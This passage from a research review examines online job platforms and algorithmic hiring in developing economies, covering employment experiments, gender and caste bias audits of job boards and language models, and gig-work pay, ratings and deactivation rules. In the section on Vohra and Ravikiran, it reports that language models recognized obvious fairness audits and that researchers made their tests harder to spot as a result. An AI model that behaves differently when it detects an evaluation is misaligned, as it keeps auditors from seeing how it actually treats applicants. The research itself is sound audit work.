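The clearest success came from South Africa. *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities* (Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,638 disadvantaged young people in courses that prepared them mainly for call-center jobs. Half of the 30 classes, chosen at random, spent about four hours of the course learning to use LinkedIn. These trainees set up profiles, asked their course manager for a recommendation, and looked up employers.

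At the end of the course, 77% of them had jobs, compared with 70% in the other classes, and the difference lasted for at least a year. Wheeler and colleagues estimate that each trainee earned between $420 and $1,100 more over that year, at least eight times what the training cost.

Trainees rarely applied for jobs through LinkedIn. They got more offers from the applications they were already making through the course, perhaps because they had read about the employers first. They also had fuller profiles, which other users viewed more often, but several employers who hired them did not mention using LinkedIn profiles when deciding whom to hire. The training did not change what trainees believed about themselves, so higher confidence probably does not explain the additional offers.

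The courses already taught people for six to eight weeks, helped them apply for jobs and worked closely with employers in a growing industry, so the result doesn't show that LinkedIn would help someone who only opened an account.

### What engagement figures leave out

The table sets the six experiments side by side. A dash means that the outcome is not among a study's main results.

| Study | Sample | Treatment | Platform measure | Employment | Earnings | Well-being |
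|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues, India | 2,662 training graduates | Registration for job adverts by text | 1.6 adverts each (19 with priority) | Down 9.2 points (4.4 with priority) | Down by a third | – |
| Jones and Sen, Mozambique | 1,357 college graduates | Text invitation to a platform | Use up 7 points on Emprego, 23 on Biscate | No clear effect | No clear effect | Life satisfaction down 3 to 5 points |
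| Vyborny and colleagues, Lahore | 9,838 adults | Calls inviting people to apply | Applications up about sevenfold, interviews in proportion | – | – | – |
| DP-WEE, Delhi | 3,391 people with high-school education | Help with registering, then messages | 65% registered | No clear effect | Higher for women with tailored than with general messages | Job satisfaction up with tailored messages |
| Afridi and colleagues, Delhi | Married couples | Platform offered to couples, with or without the wife's network | – | No change for wives; up for husbands in the network group | Up for husbands in the network group | – |
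| Wheeler and colleagues, South Africa | 1,638 trainees | Four hours of LinkedIn training | More accounts and profile views, few applications | Up 7 points | Up $420 to $1,100 over a year | – |

No single measure of platform activity predicts employment effects. In Delhi, two-thirds of people signed up, but employment stayed the same. In South Africa, employment rose even though people submitted hardly any applications on the platform. A manager at Job Shikari might have seen the registered graduates' dormant accounts as harmless, even though employment had fallen the most among these graduates.

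A worker who is holding out for a better offer keeps her account and reads each message, while a worker who decides the platform has nothing for her and takes a job nearby disappears from the records. If the company's target is the number of active users, the first worker counts as a success and the second as a loss, even if the second made the better choice.

Workers' inflated expectations can also distort a recommender. A worker who overestimates what she would gain by searching longer will skip ordinary jobs that would make her better off. A recommender that learns from her applications will then show her fewer of those jobs, so she will see less of the evidence that might have corrected her expectations.

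### Were there simply too few jobs?

A simpler explanation for the weak results is that these places had too few vacancies for any platform to help. Jones and Sen call slow job growth a key constraint in Mozambique, and their invitations went out just as the pandemic began. In Delhi, about three-quarters of participants wanted salaried work, but across urban India, only 26% of people of similar age and education had it. The South African trainees, by contrast, were preparing for an industry that was hiring.

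A scarcity of jobs can't by itself explain why people registered with Job Shikari worked less than the control group, which faced the same job market, though it could easily explain an effect of zero. Unless the difference arose by chance, something about being registered must have changed what people did. Scarcity and false hopes can also work together, since false hopes do harm only if good jobs fail to arrive.

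Even though jobs are scarce, the experiments with certificates and other information about skills raised employment slightly on average. Kreft (2025), in *Information, skills and job search*, expects similar programs to do the same in other low- and middle-income cities.

In their VoxDev review, Carranza and McKenzie say that four experiments encouraging people to use job platforms had minimal or even negative effects on employment. Besides a shortage of jobs and slow adjustment of reservation wages, they suggest that too few jobseekers and employers may have used the services, and that employers may distrust applicants from outside their usual networks. Repeating one of these experiments in places with many vacancies and places with few would help separate these explanations. If the shortage of jobs is the main problem, the platform should raise employment in the places with many vacancies.

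### Giving workers realistic expectations

If false hopes cause part of the harm, platforms could use a welcome message to tell new users how many similar people found work in the past three months, what those jobs paid and how far away they were. If a user had received no suitable offers after a month, the platform could tell them so and suggest looking elsewhere. With that second message, the graduate in the invented example who heard nothing could have stopped waiting up to four months sooner.

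Information alone may not be enough to correct job seekers' expectations. Kelley and colleagues cite an experiment in which text messages about actual wages led Mozambican university graduates to lower their expectations sooner, but the graduates remained far too optimistic. Kelley and colleagues are more hopeful about a program in Uganda that paired vocational graduates with former students of their institutes. These mentors could answer questions and explain, for example, that a career might have to begin with an unpaid internship. The graduates they advised found work more quickly.

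A company that depends on registrations has little reason to publish a low success rate, so Kelley and colleagues suggest that governments may need to provide such figures or require companies to publish them. Honest figures also risk discouraging people from searching. A year into the DP-WEE trial, men who had not been looking for work at the start were searching online 64% less than similar men in the control group. Some of them may have given up on jobs they could have had.

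## Gender, discrimination and audits of hiring platforms

A worker can also miss a job because the platform never showed it to her, or never showed her to the client. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, whenever software optimized for accepted matches learns from the choices of clients who prefer men.

### From a mild preference to an all-male list

Suppose a platform has ten equally good electricians, five men and five women, and shows each client five of them. Clients who see a man's profile request his phone number 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a woman's. If the platform picks the five at random, an average search produces 0.55 requests, and women get 45% of them. A recommender that maximizes requests will show only the five men, which raises requests by 9%, to 0.60 per search, and leaves the women with none.

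The list has only five places, which always go to the workers with the highest scores, so a difference of two percentage points in clients' choices is enough to exclude women completely. Even clients who have no preference see only men. The women get no jobs and therefore no reviews, so on a platform that ranks well-reviewed workers first, as Biscate does, they would stay at the bottom even if clients' attitudes changed.

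Switching to a target closer to the value of the work, such as sales, may not help, because prejudice can affect that too. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized experiments on poverty, describes an experiment in which customers bought less from sales agents with a female-sounding name. Purchases fell by a quarter even for the least affected agents. Without this discrimination, the women at the firm would probably have outsold the men, so a system trained on the firm's sales records would undervalue them.

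Software can also reduce discrimination. Marsheck, in *AI for social good*, cites a study in which reviewers who saw an AI-generated score for each applicant discriminated less against women. But in another study, a tool trained on a large company's past hiring made discrimination worse unless its designers accounted for groups with few examples in the data.

### How an audit isolates the algorithm

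If women on a job board see lower-paid jobs than men, the cause may be the algorithm or the women's own searches. Women may have searched more for jobs near home or with shorter hours, and the software may have responded by showing them similar jobs. The board's records combine the effects of both.

An algorithm audit avoids this problem by using fictitious workers. The auditors create pairs of profiles that are identical except for one detail, such as gender. For both profiles, they request the same kind of job, log in at the same time and follow the same script. If the system consistently treats the two profiles differently across many pairs, that detail must be the reason. The method adapts an older one, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications under different names.

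Audits that compare profiles identical except for gender can miss ways a system disadvantages women, because real men's and women's profiles differ in other ways too. For example, a system that gives low scores to anyone with a gap in their work history could pass such an audit and still put women at a disadvantage if they have more gaps than men.

### Four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards, which together have over 100 million active jobseekers a month. They created 2,240 profiles in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, covering 35 types of job on each board. Each pair of profiles consisted of a man and a woman with equivalent education, experience and current jobs who wanted the same type of work.

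The researchers published both profiles in a pair at the same moment and immediately saved the first 100 jobs shown to each. Two weeks later they logged in to both profiles again, saved the top ten recommendations for each, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten. They repeated this twice more at two-week intervals. Because they always applied to all ten recommended jobs, later differences could not come from men and women making different choices.

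The experiment collected 177,320 recommendations between 2020 and 2021. The woman in a pair also saw about 88 of every 100 jobs that the man saw. The remaining jobs differed in several ways.

| | Jobs that only one of the pair saw | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for men | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| More experience requested of men | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| More stereotypically female wording for women | 0.58 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations |
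| More stereotypically male wording for men | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |

Zhang and Kuhn scored how strongly each of the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads suggests a man or a woman, using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Jobs that only women saw were more likely to ask for patience, carefulness or a certain physical appearance, and to offer flexible hours. Jobs that only men saw more often mentioned leadership, overtime and night work.

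The table also explains why two versions of the study report different gaps in female wording. The abstract of the earlier version, *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2024), gives the gap as 0.58, while the later abstract gives 0.07. Both figures come from the same experiment. The first compares only the jobs that either the man or the woman in a pair saw but the other didn't, which made up 12.4% of each list. The rest of the two lists was identical, so the gap across all recommendations is 0.576 × 0.124, or about 0.07. This smaller figure is the better guide to how differently the boards treated men and women overall.

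### Where the gap came from

When the profiles first went online, they had not been used to click on anything and no recruiter had seen them. The boards could use only the profiles' contents, which differed within a pair only in gender and name. The gaps in wording, experience and firm size were already about as large as over the whole experiment, though the pay gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards match the text of profiles with the text of ads, and that this matching uses the jobseeker's declared gender.

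Recruiters' reactions and the profiles' own applications had less effect, though their effect may have grown over time. Among the top ten recommendations, the gap in female wording grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations at the start to more than 0.10 by the last round. The gap might widen further for a real jobseeker who kept following the board's recommendations and shrink for one who ignored them.

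The audit can't show where the matching software got its associations. The boards may have trained it on earlier recruiters' choices, which would have built in employers' habits from the start, or it may have learned the associations from ordinary text.

The gaps are small partly because the two profiles in each pair were for the same narrow type of job. Such an audit can't detect whether a platform steers women toward cleaning and men toward driving. The profiles also described educated workers who earned about twice the average urban wage, so the result may not apply to an app for domestic workers. But it shows that serious bias isn't inevitable, even on boards that use gender directly.

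### Language models that choose between candidates

Employers and platforms also use language models to screen applications. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 job ads from the Indian government's employment portal. For each ad, they asked the models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", describing the two as equally qualified.

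The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for the model Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. The models had no information about the candidates except their gender, so even a slight leaning could decide every answer, as with the electricians. Ministral would not necessarily reject almost every woman if it had real résumés to compare.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model so that it chose women half the time. Most still chose them for worse-paid jobs. The smallest of these pay gaps was about 9%, and Ministral's was 57%. One model favored women by 16%. A platform could therefore report equal numbers of interviews for men and women while sending them to very different jobs. Llama 3.1 was more likely to pick women for flexible jobs and men for jobs with night shifts and travel, a pattern similar to that on the Chinese boards.

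About 2% of the ads openly asked for a man or a woman, and the models' answers usually matched these requests. Agreement ranged from 55% to 92%, on a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement.

More recent models do better in some tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five of them on job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients who differed only in names suggesting their race and gender. None of the 36 differences they had planned to examine was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, they could also rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest racial penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid.

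The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate on a list of four gained about a tenth of a place. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A platform could remove the advantage of being listed first by shuffling the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models recognized obvious audits. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But ties don't show how the models would rank ordinary applications, so the researchers relied on rankings in which the applicants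 also differed in quality, which made the test harder to spot.

Other audits have found bias in both directions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of the ten models tested were biased against men in at least one industry. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, used more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs and found that the gender gap varied by occupation. Because the results vary this much, a platform can't rely on someone else's audit of a different model, or even of the same model doing a different task.

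### Caste, religion and language

In India, a surname can reveal caste, just as a first name can reveal gender. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias linked to caste surnames. Earlier evidence is mixed. The paper cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the caste, gender or region suggested by names in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect.

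A recommender that can process surnames could learn clients' caste preferences even if the platform removed the caste field from its forms. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Google's Gemini identified members of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups once treated as "untouchable", from their names with 93.3% accuracy in the state of Bihar. Names in Rajasthan were less indicative of caste.

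Workers also ask chatbots what to charge. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by asking what salary, raise or fee an Indian software worker should expect or request. When the questions differed only in one stated fact, such as the worker's caste, religion, gender or whether they came from a city or a village, the answers differed by 20.2% on average.

That average counts every difference as positive, so it includes erratic changes that favor no particular group. Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently the same groups came out ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model averaged above 0.35. Much of the 20% may therefore be instability rather than steady prejudice. Someone who gets a low figure and acts on it is worse off either way, but reducing instability would require a different fix from reducing prejudice.

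Language also changed the results. When the researchers asked in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the average gap fell from 14% to 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 27% to 39% for DeepSeek V3.2. A company that audits its voice recruiter only in English could miss what happens in the calls most of its applicants receive.

Combinations of characteristics can also matter. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined six models across 2,820 hiring scenarios and found sharp increases in some harms, such as tokenism, for disabled candidates who also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste. None of these audits isolates the effect of age, which is probably the main concern for the mason in Delhi who waits until the younger men have gone.

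### Applications and hires on a Nigerian platform

Data from Nigeria's largest online job platform show what a recommender trained on real hires might learn. In *Firm Culture*, Archibong, Annan and colleagues (2025) studied 194,190 applicants and over 1.3 million applications from 2016 to 2018. Only a third of the applicants were women, and about 2% of applications led to a hire.

Some of the gap between men and women arises before any employer makes a decision. In *Information Frictions and Gender Inequality in Online Labor Markets*, Archibong, Annan and colleagues (2026) report that women applied to fewer jobs than men, and to lower-level jobs than equally qualified men. Hiring managers then preferred qualified men to equally qualified women.

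The hiring penalty for women depended on ethnicity. Men from the manager's own ethnic group were about 20% more likely than average to get the job, and women from that group were about 5% less likely. (The figures in the 2026 summary are 15% and 10%.) Women from other ethnic groups faced no similar penalty. Interviews with managers suggest that some avoided hiring women from their own group because they expected clients or colleagues from that group to object to a woman in the role.

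A recommender trained on these decisions could learn to show managers men of their own ethnicity. An audit that changed only the applicant's gender and averaged the results across all managers and applicants might miss most of this bias, because the penalty applies only to women who share the manager's ethnicity.

In two experiments on the platform, women who saw information about how men and women matched with jobs became more interested in senior posts, and those who saw that employers were committed to diversity applied for more of them. Female hiring managers who received information about gender patterns in hiring ranked qualified women 27 percentage points higher for senior roles, but male managers who received it ranked them 13 points lower. Archibong and colleagues warn that these findings are early, and they had not finished analyzing the effects on actual hiring. Since 98% of the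 applicants had tertiary education, the results may not apply to informal work.

### When monitoring changes who gets hired

Employers' choices also depend on their worries, which a platform can change. In *Hidden Discrimination in Frictional Labor Markets*, Macchi and Raisaro (2026) ran an experiment with 921 employers in car repair, welding and carpentry in Kampala, Uganda. About 2% of the firms' workers were women. Employers chose trainees for a one-month trial from a pool with equal numbers of men and women.

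A third of the employers chose with no outside help, and they selected men at a rate 10 percentage points higher than the rate for women. Another third knew that someone would visit each week to discourage new workers from stealing, and their gap was 16.7 points. For the remaining third, the weekly visits were to make sure that new workers were safe and treated with respect. Their gap was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

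The employers' beliefs explain the pattern. They thought women were more honest than men, which gave women an advantage as long as theft was hard to prevent. Visits to prevent theft removed that advantage, and employers selected more men and about the same number of women. Many also worried that hiring a woman would lead to harassment or distraction in the workshop. When visits addressed that worry, employers selected more women and about the same number of men.

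In tests of 182 trainees, men and women had similar technical skills and were equally likely to cheat. The employers were therefore wrong about women's honesty as well as their skills, and the mistake about honesty had hidden some of the effect of prejudice.

Many platforms track workers' locations, check their identities and handle payments, which makes clients worry less about dishonesty. If clients think like the employers in Kampala, these features could reduce women's share of the work even if the algorithm stayed the same. A recommender would then learn from the new choices and show women less often. Verifying clients and following up on reports of harassment might have the opposite effect. These are guesses, since the experiment took place in workshops and measured only whom employers selected for a trial. Still, they suggest that a platform should check whether women's share of jobs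 changes whenever it adds a monitoring feature.

### Testing gender preferences in Mozambique

McKenzie and Piza set out to measure what happens when a platform asks clients whether they want a man or a woman. Their trial, on a Mozambican platform that closely resembles Biscate, randomly assigns clients to one of five groups:

| Group | Matching method | Uses a survey of client preferences | Uses client's gender preference |
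|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing algorithm | No | No |
| 2 | Existing algorithm | Yes | No |
| 3 | Existing algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | AI | Not stated | No |
| 5 | AI | Not stated | Yes |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of gender preferences under the existing algorithm, and comparing groups 4 and 5 would show their effect under AI matching. The trial's four main outcomes are the shares of searches that lead to a request for a worker's details, to contact with the worker and to a work contract, and the share of contracts that go to women. Earnings are not a main outcome. The trial was due to end in June 2026, but McKenzie and Piza's registry entry contains no results, and they don't appear to have published any elsewhere.

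The fourth outcome is useful because most platforms don't aim for it, but it could mislead when the total number of contracts changes. Suppose the existing algorithm produces 100 contracts, 20 of them for women, and AI matching produces 120, with 18% for women. Women get about 22 contracts instead of 20, even though their share has fallen. They could still be worse off if the extra jobs pay less. This question matters in Mozambique, where *The gendered impact of digital jobs platforms* found that only men gained on average.

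As with the Danish job-search advice, the effects could also change if the platform used one method for everyone. The trial randomizes clients, but the groups share the same workers, so a plumber who gets a job from a client in group 5 may be too busy to work for a client in group 1.

### Client preferences and equal access

Platforms have good reasons to let clients state a gender preference. A welder who travels across Maputo to a client who won't hire women loses her morning and her bus fare, and she could have been spared the trip if the platform had recorded the client's preference. A woman who lives alone may feel safer with a female plumber. Many households ask for women in cleaning and childcare, so ignoring the request could leave women with less work. Zhang and Kuhn add that when a recommender uses gender to predict who wants flexible hours, women with typical preferences find such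 jobs faster.

One argument for equal access is that many client preferences rest on mistakes. The employers in Kampala expected women to be worse at the work, but tests showed no difference. A client who never sees a female welder cannot find this out. Ranking also magnifies preferences, so a slight preference for men among some clients can deny women access to all clients. And if a platform uses gender to guess which jobs workers want, it disadvantages any woman who wants something unusual, such as night work at higher pay.

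Equal access can reduce the number of matches. In the example of the electricians, the platform would lose one request in twelve if it chose at random instead of showing only men. If it reserved two of the five places for women, it would lose one in fifteen, and women would get 36% of the requests. Some of the clients behind those lost requests would give up, and nobody would get the job. But where repairs are urgent and clients have few other ways to find an electrician, most would probably hire someone on the list.

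A platform could treat these preferences differently depending on the reason for them. It could honor a client's request for a woman if the client would be alone with the worker, but refuse to let clients filter by gender for work on a building site. This would be hard to enforce, since clients can invent reasons and the recommender could still learn preferences the platform refused to record. Banning open requests has the same weakness. Chinese job boards have in effect stopped employers from asking for men or women in ads, but some still let them set a target gender that only their recruiters can see. Recruiters told Zhang and Kuhn that employers rarely use this option.

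Platforms could learn jobseekers' preferences more simply by asking about the hours, travel and conditions they want, as Zhang and Kuhn suggest. Platforms would then have less need to infer those preferences from gender, and a woman who wanted night shifts could say so and see them.

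## Assigning gig work by algorithm: pay, ratings and deactivation

Ride-hailing, delivery and cleaning apps usually offer a worker one task at a time instead of a list to choose from, often with only seconds to answer. A job board, by contrast, can show her night shifts if she asks for them. The company behind the app commonly sets the price too, and it can suspend her account. Uber alone manages about nine million drivers this way.

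A poor recommendation costs a jobseeker one wasted application, but a poor assignment rule affects every hour that a driver works.

### Who gets the next order

When a customer orders dinner, the software finds available riders nearby, predicts how soon each could reach the restaurant and offers the job to one of them. Some systems collect orders for a few seconds and assign them together, which can shorten the total wait even if one customer doesn't get the nearest rider.

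Delivery software usually aims to minimize the customer's waiting time, which doesn't account for where the delivery takes the rider. In a hypothetical city, one order pays 60 rupees for a 20-minute trip to a suburb where nobody orders food, so the rider spends another 20 minutes riding back unpaid. Another pays 45 rupees for a 20-minute trip within the center. The suburban order works out at 90 rupees an hour and the central one at 135, although the suburban one looks better on a screen that shows only the fare. Software that minimizes waiting time will give the suburban order to whichever rider is closest.

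### Shorter waits and fewer paid hours

The number of riders matters more than which of them gets an order. Suppose a delivery zone has 60 orders an hour. Each takes 30 minutes from restaurant to door and pays the rider 40 rupees, with nothing for waiting or for riding to the restaurant. The more riders are available, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to the restaurant. As a rule of thumb, four times as many available riders halve that distance.

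| | 10 free riders | 40 free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a rider to reach the restaurant | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Riders logged in | 48 | 74 |
| Orders per rider per hour | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Paid minutes per rider per hour | 37.5 | 24 |
| Rider's pay per hour | 50 rupees | 32 rupees |
| Platform's total payments to riders per hour | 2,400 rupees | 2,400 rupees |

In every hour of business, the 26 additional riders spend a total of 26 hours logged in and save customers a total of four hours of waiting. The platform pays by the order, so it gets faster deliveries for the same money. If it had to pay 30 rupees an hour for the time between deliveries, the additional riders would cost it 780 rupees an hour, or 13 rupees an order, and it would recruit them only if faster service was worth that much.

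Faster service may bring in more customers, but orders would have to rise by 54% for each rider to earn as much as before. Riders can also log in to a second app while they wait, which wastes less of their time but adds to the number of riders on each app.

Higher fares may not raise drivers' hourly earnings for long if anyone can join the platform. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) used Uber's records from American cities to study the effects of fare increases. Drivers earned more per hour at first. Then they worked longer hours, demand fell, and they spent less of their time carrying passengers. Within about two months, their hourly earnings were roughly back where they had started.

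Limiting the number of drivers also harms some of them. New York City sets minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers with a formula based partly on the share of their time they spend with passengers. In 2024, Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at slow times. This reduced unpaid waiting for the drivers who were still logged in, but those locked out could not work.

### Pay that changes from trip to trip

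Many ride-hailing companies forecast demand and adjust fares constantly. A higher fare on a rainy evening brings out more drivers and leads some passengers to take the bus, so those who still want a car can get one. The company can judge the system by completed trips and commission.

Neither figure measures how stable a driver's income is. A driver who rents a car for 400 rupees a day can manage on a steady 600. If he earns 900 one day and 300 the next, his average is the same, but every other day he falls 100 rupees short of the rent and has to use savings or borrow to cover it.

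The best audit of such a system using workers' own data is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Afterwards, drivers earned less and waited longer for trips, and Uber kept a larger share of the fare. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal between drivers.

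The researchers could see each driver's pay but not the code that determined it. Because they compared two periods, some of the change may have had other causes, such as more drivers joining. The drivers also chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Still, the study measured pay directly from trip records, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey of what drivers remember.

Bonuses can also give a platform a reason to withhold orders from riders who are close to earning one. Suppose a delivery rider earns 40 rupees an order and a bonus of 150 rupees for completing 20 orders in a day. Her twentieth order is worth 190 rupees to her, and she may ride through a storm to get it, but the platform would save 150 rupees by sending it to someone else. Having this incentive doesn't mean that any platform acts on it, and a rider can't tell from one slow evening whether hers does. An audit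 could test for it by comparing how long riders wait for their nineteenth and twentieth orders with how long they wait at the same time of day when no bonus is at stake.

### Acceptance rates

When a worker declines an order, the software has to offer it to someone else and the customer waits longer, so platforms have a reason to favor workers who accept nearly everything. Uber sorts drivers into performance categories that affect who gets priority for trips, and a Dutch court has said this has a disciplining and instructing effect.

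Drivers also have good reasons to refuse. The fare may not cover the fuel needed to reach a distant pickup, or the destination may be a street where someone recently robbed a driver. A platform that measures reliability by acceptance rate counts both refusals as unreliability.

Refusals are also useful information. If eight riders turn down the same order, it probably pays too little. Once a platform penalizes refusals, more riders will accept orders at a loss, and a high acceptance rate is no longer evidence that the orders are worth taking.

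### Why nearly everyone has five stars

Platforms use customers' ratings to decide who gets work and who loses an account. If a cleaning platform removes anyone whose average falls below 4.7, a cleaner can lose her account because more than three in ten clients gave her four stars, even if the rest gave her five. To avoid harming her, a client who knows this may give five stars to work that was merely good.

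In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings in an online labor market rose strongly over time, and that better work could not fully explain the rise. Clients were much more candid when the platform also asked them for private feedback, and this feedback predicted a freelancer's later performance better than the public ratings did.

Rating inflation hurts clients because they can no longer tell an excellent cleaner from an adequate one. It also hurts the excellent cleaner, who can't use her rating to justify a higher price.

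Strict cutoffs also remove people by chance. In another invented case, a platform checks each new cleaner after 20 ratings and removes anyone averaging below 4.7. Nine in ten cleaners are good. A good cleaner has a 5% chance of getting one star from any client, perhaps because of the client's bad mood, and a poor cleaner has a 10% chance. All other ratings are five stars, so two one-star ratings are enough to fail. The rule removes 61% of the poor cleaners, but also 26% of the good ones. Of every 30 people it removes, about 24 are good at the job.

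Waiting for more ratings would reduce these errors, but the platform would send poor cleaners to more homes in the meantime. It could also call the two unhappy clients before acting.

### Deactivation when replacements are waiting

Platforms also deactivate workers for suspected fraud or after complaints. The software estimates the chance that an account is fraudulent, and the company decides how high that chance must be before it closes the account.

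The probability of fraud at which a platform should close a rider's account depends on whose losses count. Suppose a fraudulent rider costs the platform 5,000 rupees and replacing an honest one costs 500. The platform saves money by closing every account with more than a 9% chance of fraud. But an honest rider who loses the account also loses, say, 15,000 rupees of income before finding other work. If the platform counted that loss too, it would close only accounts with more than about a 76% chance of fraud.

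Oversupply makes this worse. With 40 riders available in the zone, replacing one costs the company almost nothing, so it has less reason to check for mistakes or hear an appeal, and its recorded fraud will fall either way.

### Domestic help in minutes

In India, the on-demand model has recently spread to housework. Snabbit, Pronto and Urban Company have offered cleaners who arrive within about 15 minutes of a booking. Digital Journal's *India's domestic workers go online as instant services boom* (2026) describes women training for one such start-up by folding bedsheets while timed with a stopwatch.

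A company can promise a cleaner in minutes only if it keeps some cleaners free nearby. If it pays them for a whole shift, it pays for their idle time and so has a reason not to recruit too many. If it pays by the job, the cleaners wait unpaid, and arrival times and completed bookings do not show the difference.

Traditionally, a domestic worker goes to the same few households every day. If she takes short bookings from strangers instead, she may gain new clients and a record of her work, but she may lose steady income and an employer who would lend her money or hold her job while she was ill. A stopwatch measures her speed, which is only part of what the household wants, and doesn't measure how tired she is by the sixth flat.

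### What Fairwork scores measure

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, has published the most widely used comparisons of platforms in developing economies. It gives each platform up to ten points, two for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its report on 11 platforms in India, Fairwork (2024) explains that it bases its ratings on published documents, evidence from the companies and interviews with workers. BigBasket, Swiggy, Urban Company and Zomato scored highest, with six points each, while Ola, Porter and Uber got none, according to Inc42's *Ola, Uber, Porter Score Zero Points On Fairwork’s Rating For Gig Workers*.

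Scores in Brazil were much lower. Fairwork (2025) rated ten platforms there, including iFood, Uber and Parafuzo, which sends cleaners to people's homes. InDrive and Superprof got one point each and the other eight got zero.

Fairwork awards a point only if it finds enough evidence that a platform meets a standard. A zero can therefore mean that conditions are bad or that the company didn't show they were good. The Brazilian team interviewed 88 workers in 26 cities, an average of fewer than nine per platform. That is enough to find out how a platform treats workers but not to estimate what they typically earn. The scores are most useful for checking specific policies, such as whether a deactivated worker can appeal. Fairwork counts 140 changes platforms have made to how they manage workers, including better appeals, though it can't rule out that some would have happened anyway.

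None of these researchers observed an assignment algorithm at work. Fairwork infers how the systems behave from documents and interviews. Binns and colleagues observed the trips and payments that resulted from one, and Hall and colleagues had the company's own records of fares and hours. To find out whether a platform gives fewer orders to riders who refuse work, researchers would need its log of every offer, including offers to other riders, and workers can't supply that log.

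### Evidence that workers gain

Many people choose gig work because it is better than their alternatives. For its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2021), the ILO surveyed app-based drivers and delivery workers in developing countries, including Ghana, India and Indonesia. Common reasons they gave for joining were a lack of other work, flexible hours and better pay than in other available jobs. Taxi drivers averaged 65 hours a week and delivery workers 59, so for many of them flexibility can't have meant short hours.

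A 2017 survey by the University of Indonesia's Demographic Institute found that full-time Gojek motorcycle drivers earned more on average than the local minimum wage. But a survey of working drivers misses those who quit because they earned too little. A fair comparison would also subtract fuel, repairs and the cost of the motorcycle from earnings, and account for the hours worked.

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) estimated from American Uber data that drivers who could change their hours at any moment gained more than twice as much as they would have under less flexible arrangements. The benefit of flexibility should be smaller where a driver who logs off loses a bonus or a place in the queue, or where rent on the vehicle forces him to work every day.

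Open entry also helps people whom employers overlook. Some of the men still waiting at Delhi's labour chowk at sunset might gladly ride for 32 rupees an hour. But total pay in the invented delivery zone is the same with 74 riders as with 48, so the 26 newcomers' combined earnings of about 840 rupees an hour come entirely from what the other 48 used to earn. This transfer between workers may be fair if the newcomers are poorer, but a platform that reports how many people it has given work to will count it as a pure gain.

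### What the new rules require

The ILO adopted Convention 193, its new treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, but it isn't in force yet. In India, *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act* (Government of Karnataka, 2025) has applied since May 2025. The table compares what the two require of platforms, using the Convention's adopted text.

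| | Convention 193 | Karnataka's law |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers before they start which automated systems monitor them or make decisions, and how these affect conditions and access to work | Tell workers how to ask about the parameters that affect fares, earnings and customer feedback |
| Refusing a task | Allow it in imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences | State in the contract that workers may refuse tasks |
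| Harmful decisions | Explain significant ones in writing, on request | Give valid written reasons for deactivation |
| Deactivation | Review it on request, as appropriate; no discriminatory or unlawful grounds | Give 14 days' notice, except in cases of bodily harm |
| Human involvement | "Appropriate" involvement in explanations and reviews | Provide a human contact who speaks a language the worker knows |

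Karnataka's clause on the right to refuse tasks doesn't expressly stop a platform from sending fewer orders to riders who use that right. But the law defines termination to include any material restriction of a worker's access to the platform, however short, so a court might decide that a sharp cut in orders counts.

De Stefano reads Convention 193 in a similar way, arguing that "suspension" can include quietly lowering a worker's visibility. He also thinks a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. But he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and governments and courts may read the convention more narrowly. The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled the wording of these articles in private, so the record contains little to confirm either reading. The convention also tells governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information,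 and companies could cite this to justify vague explanations.

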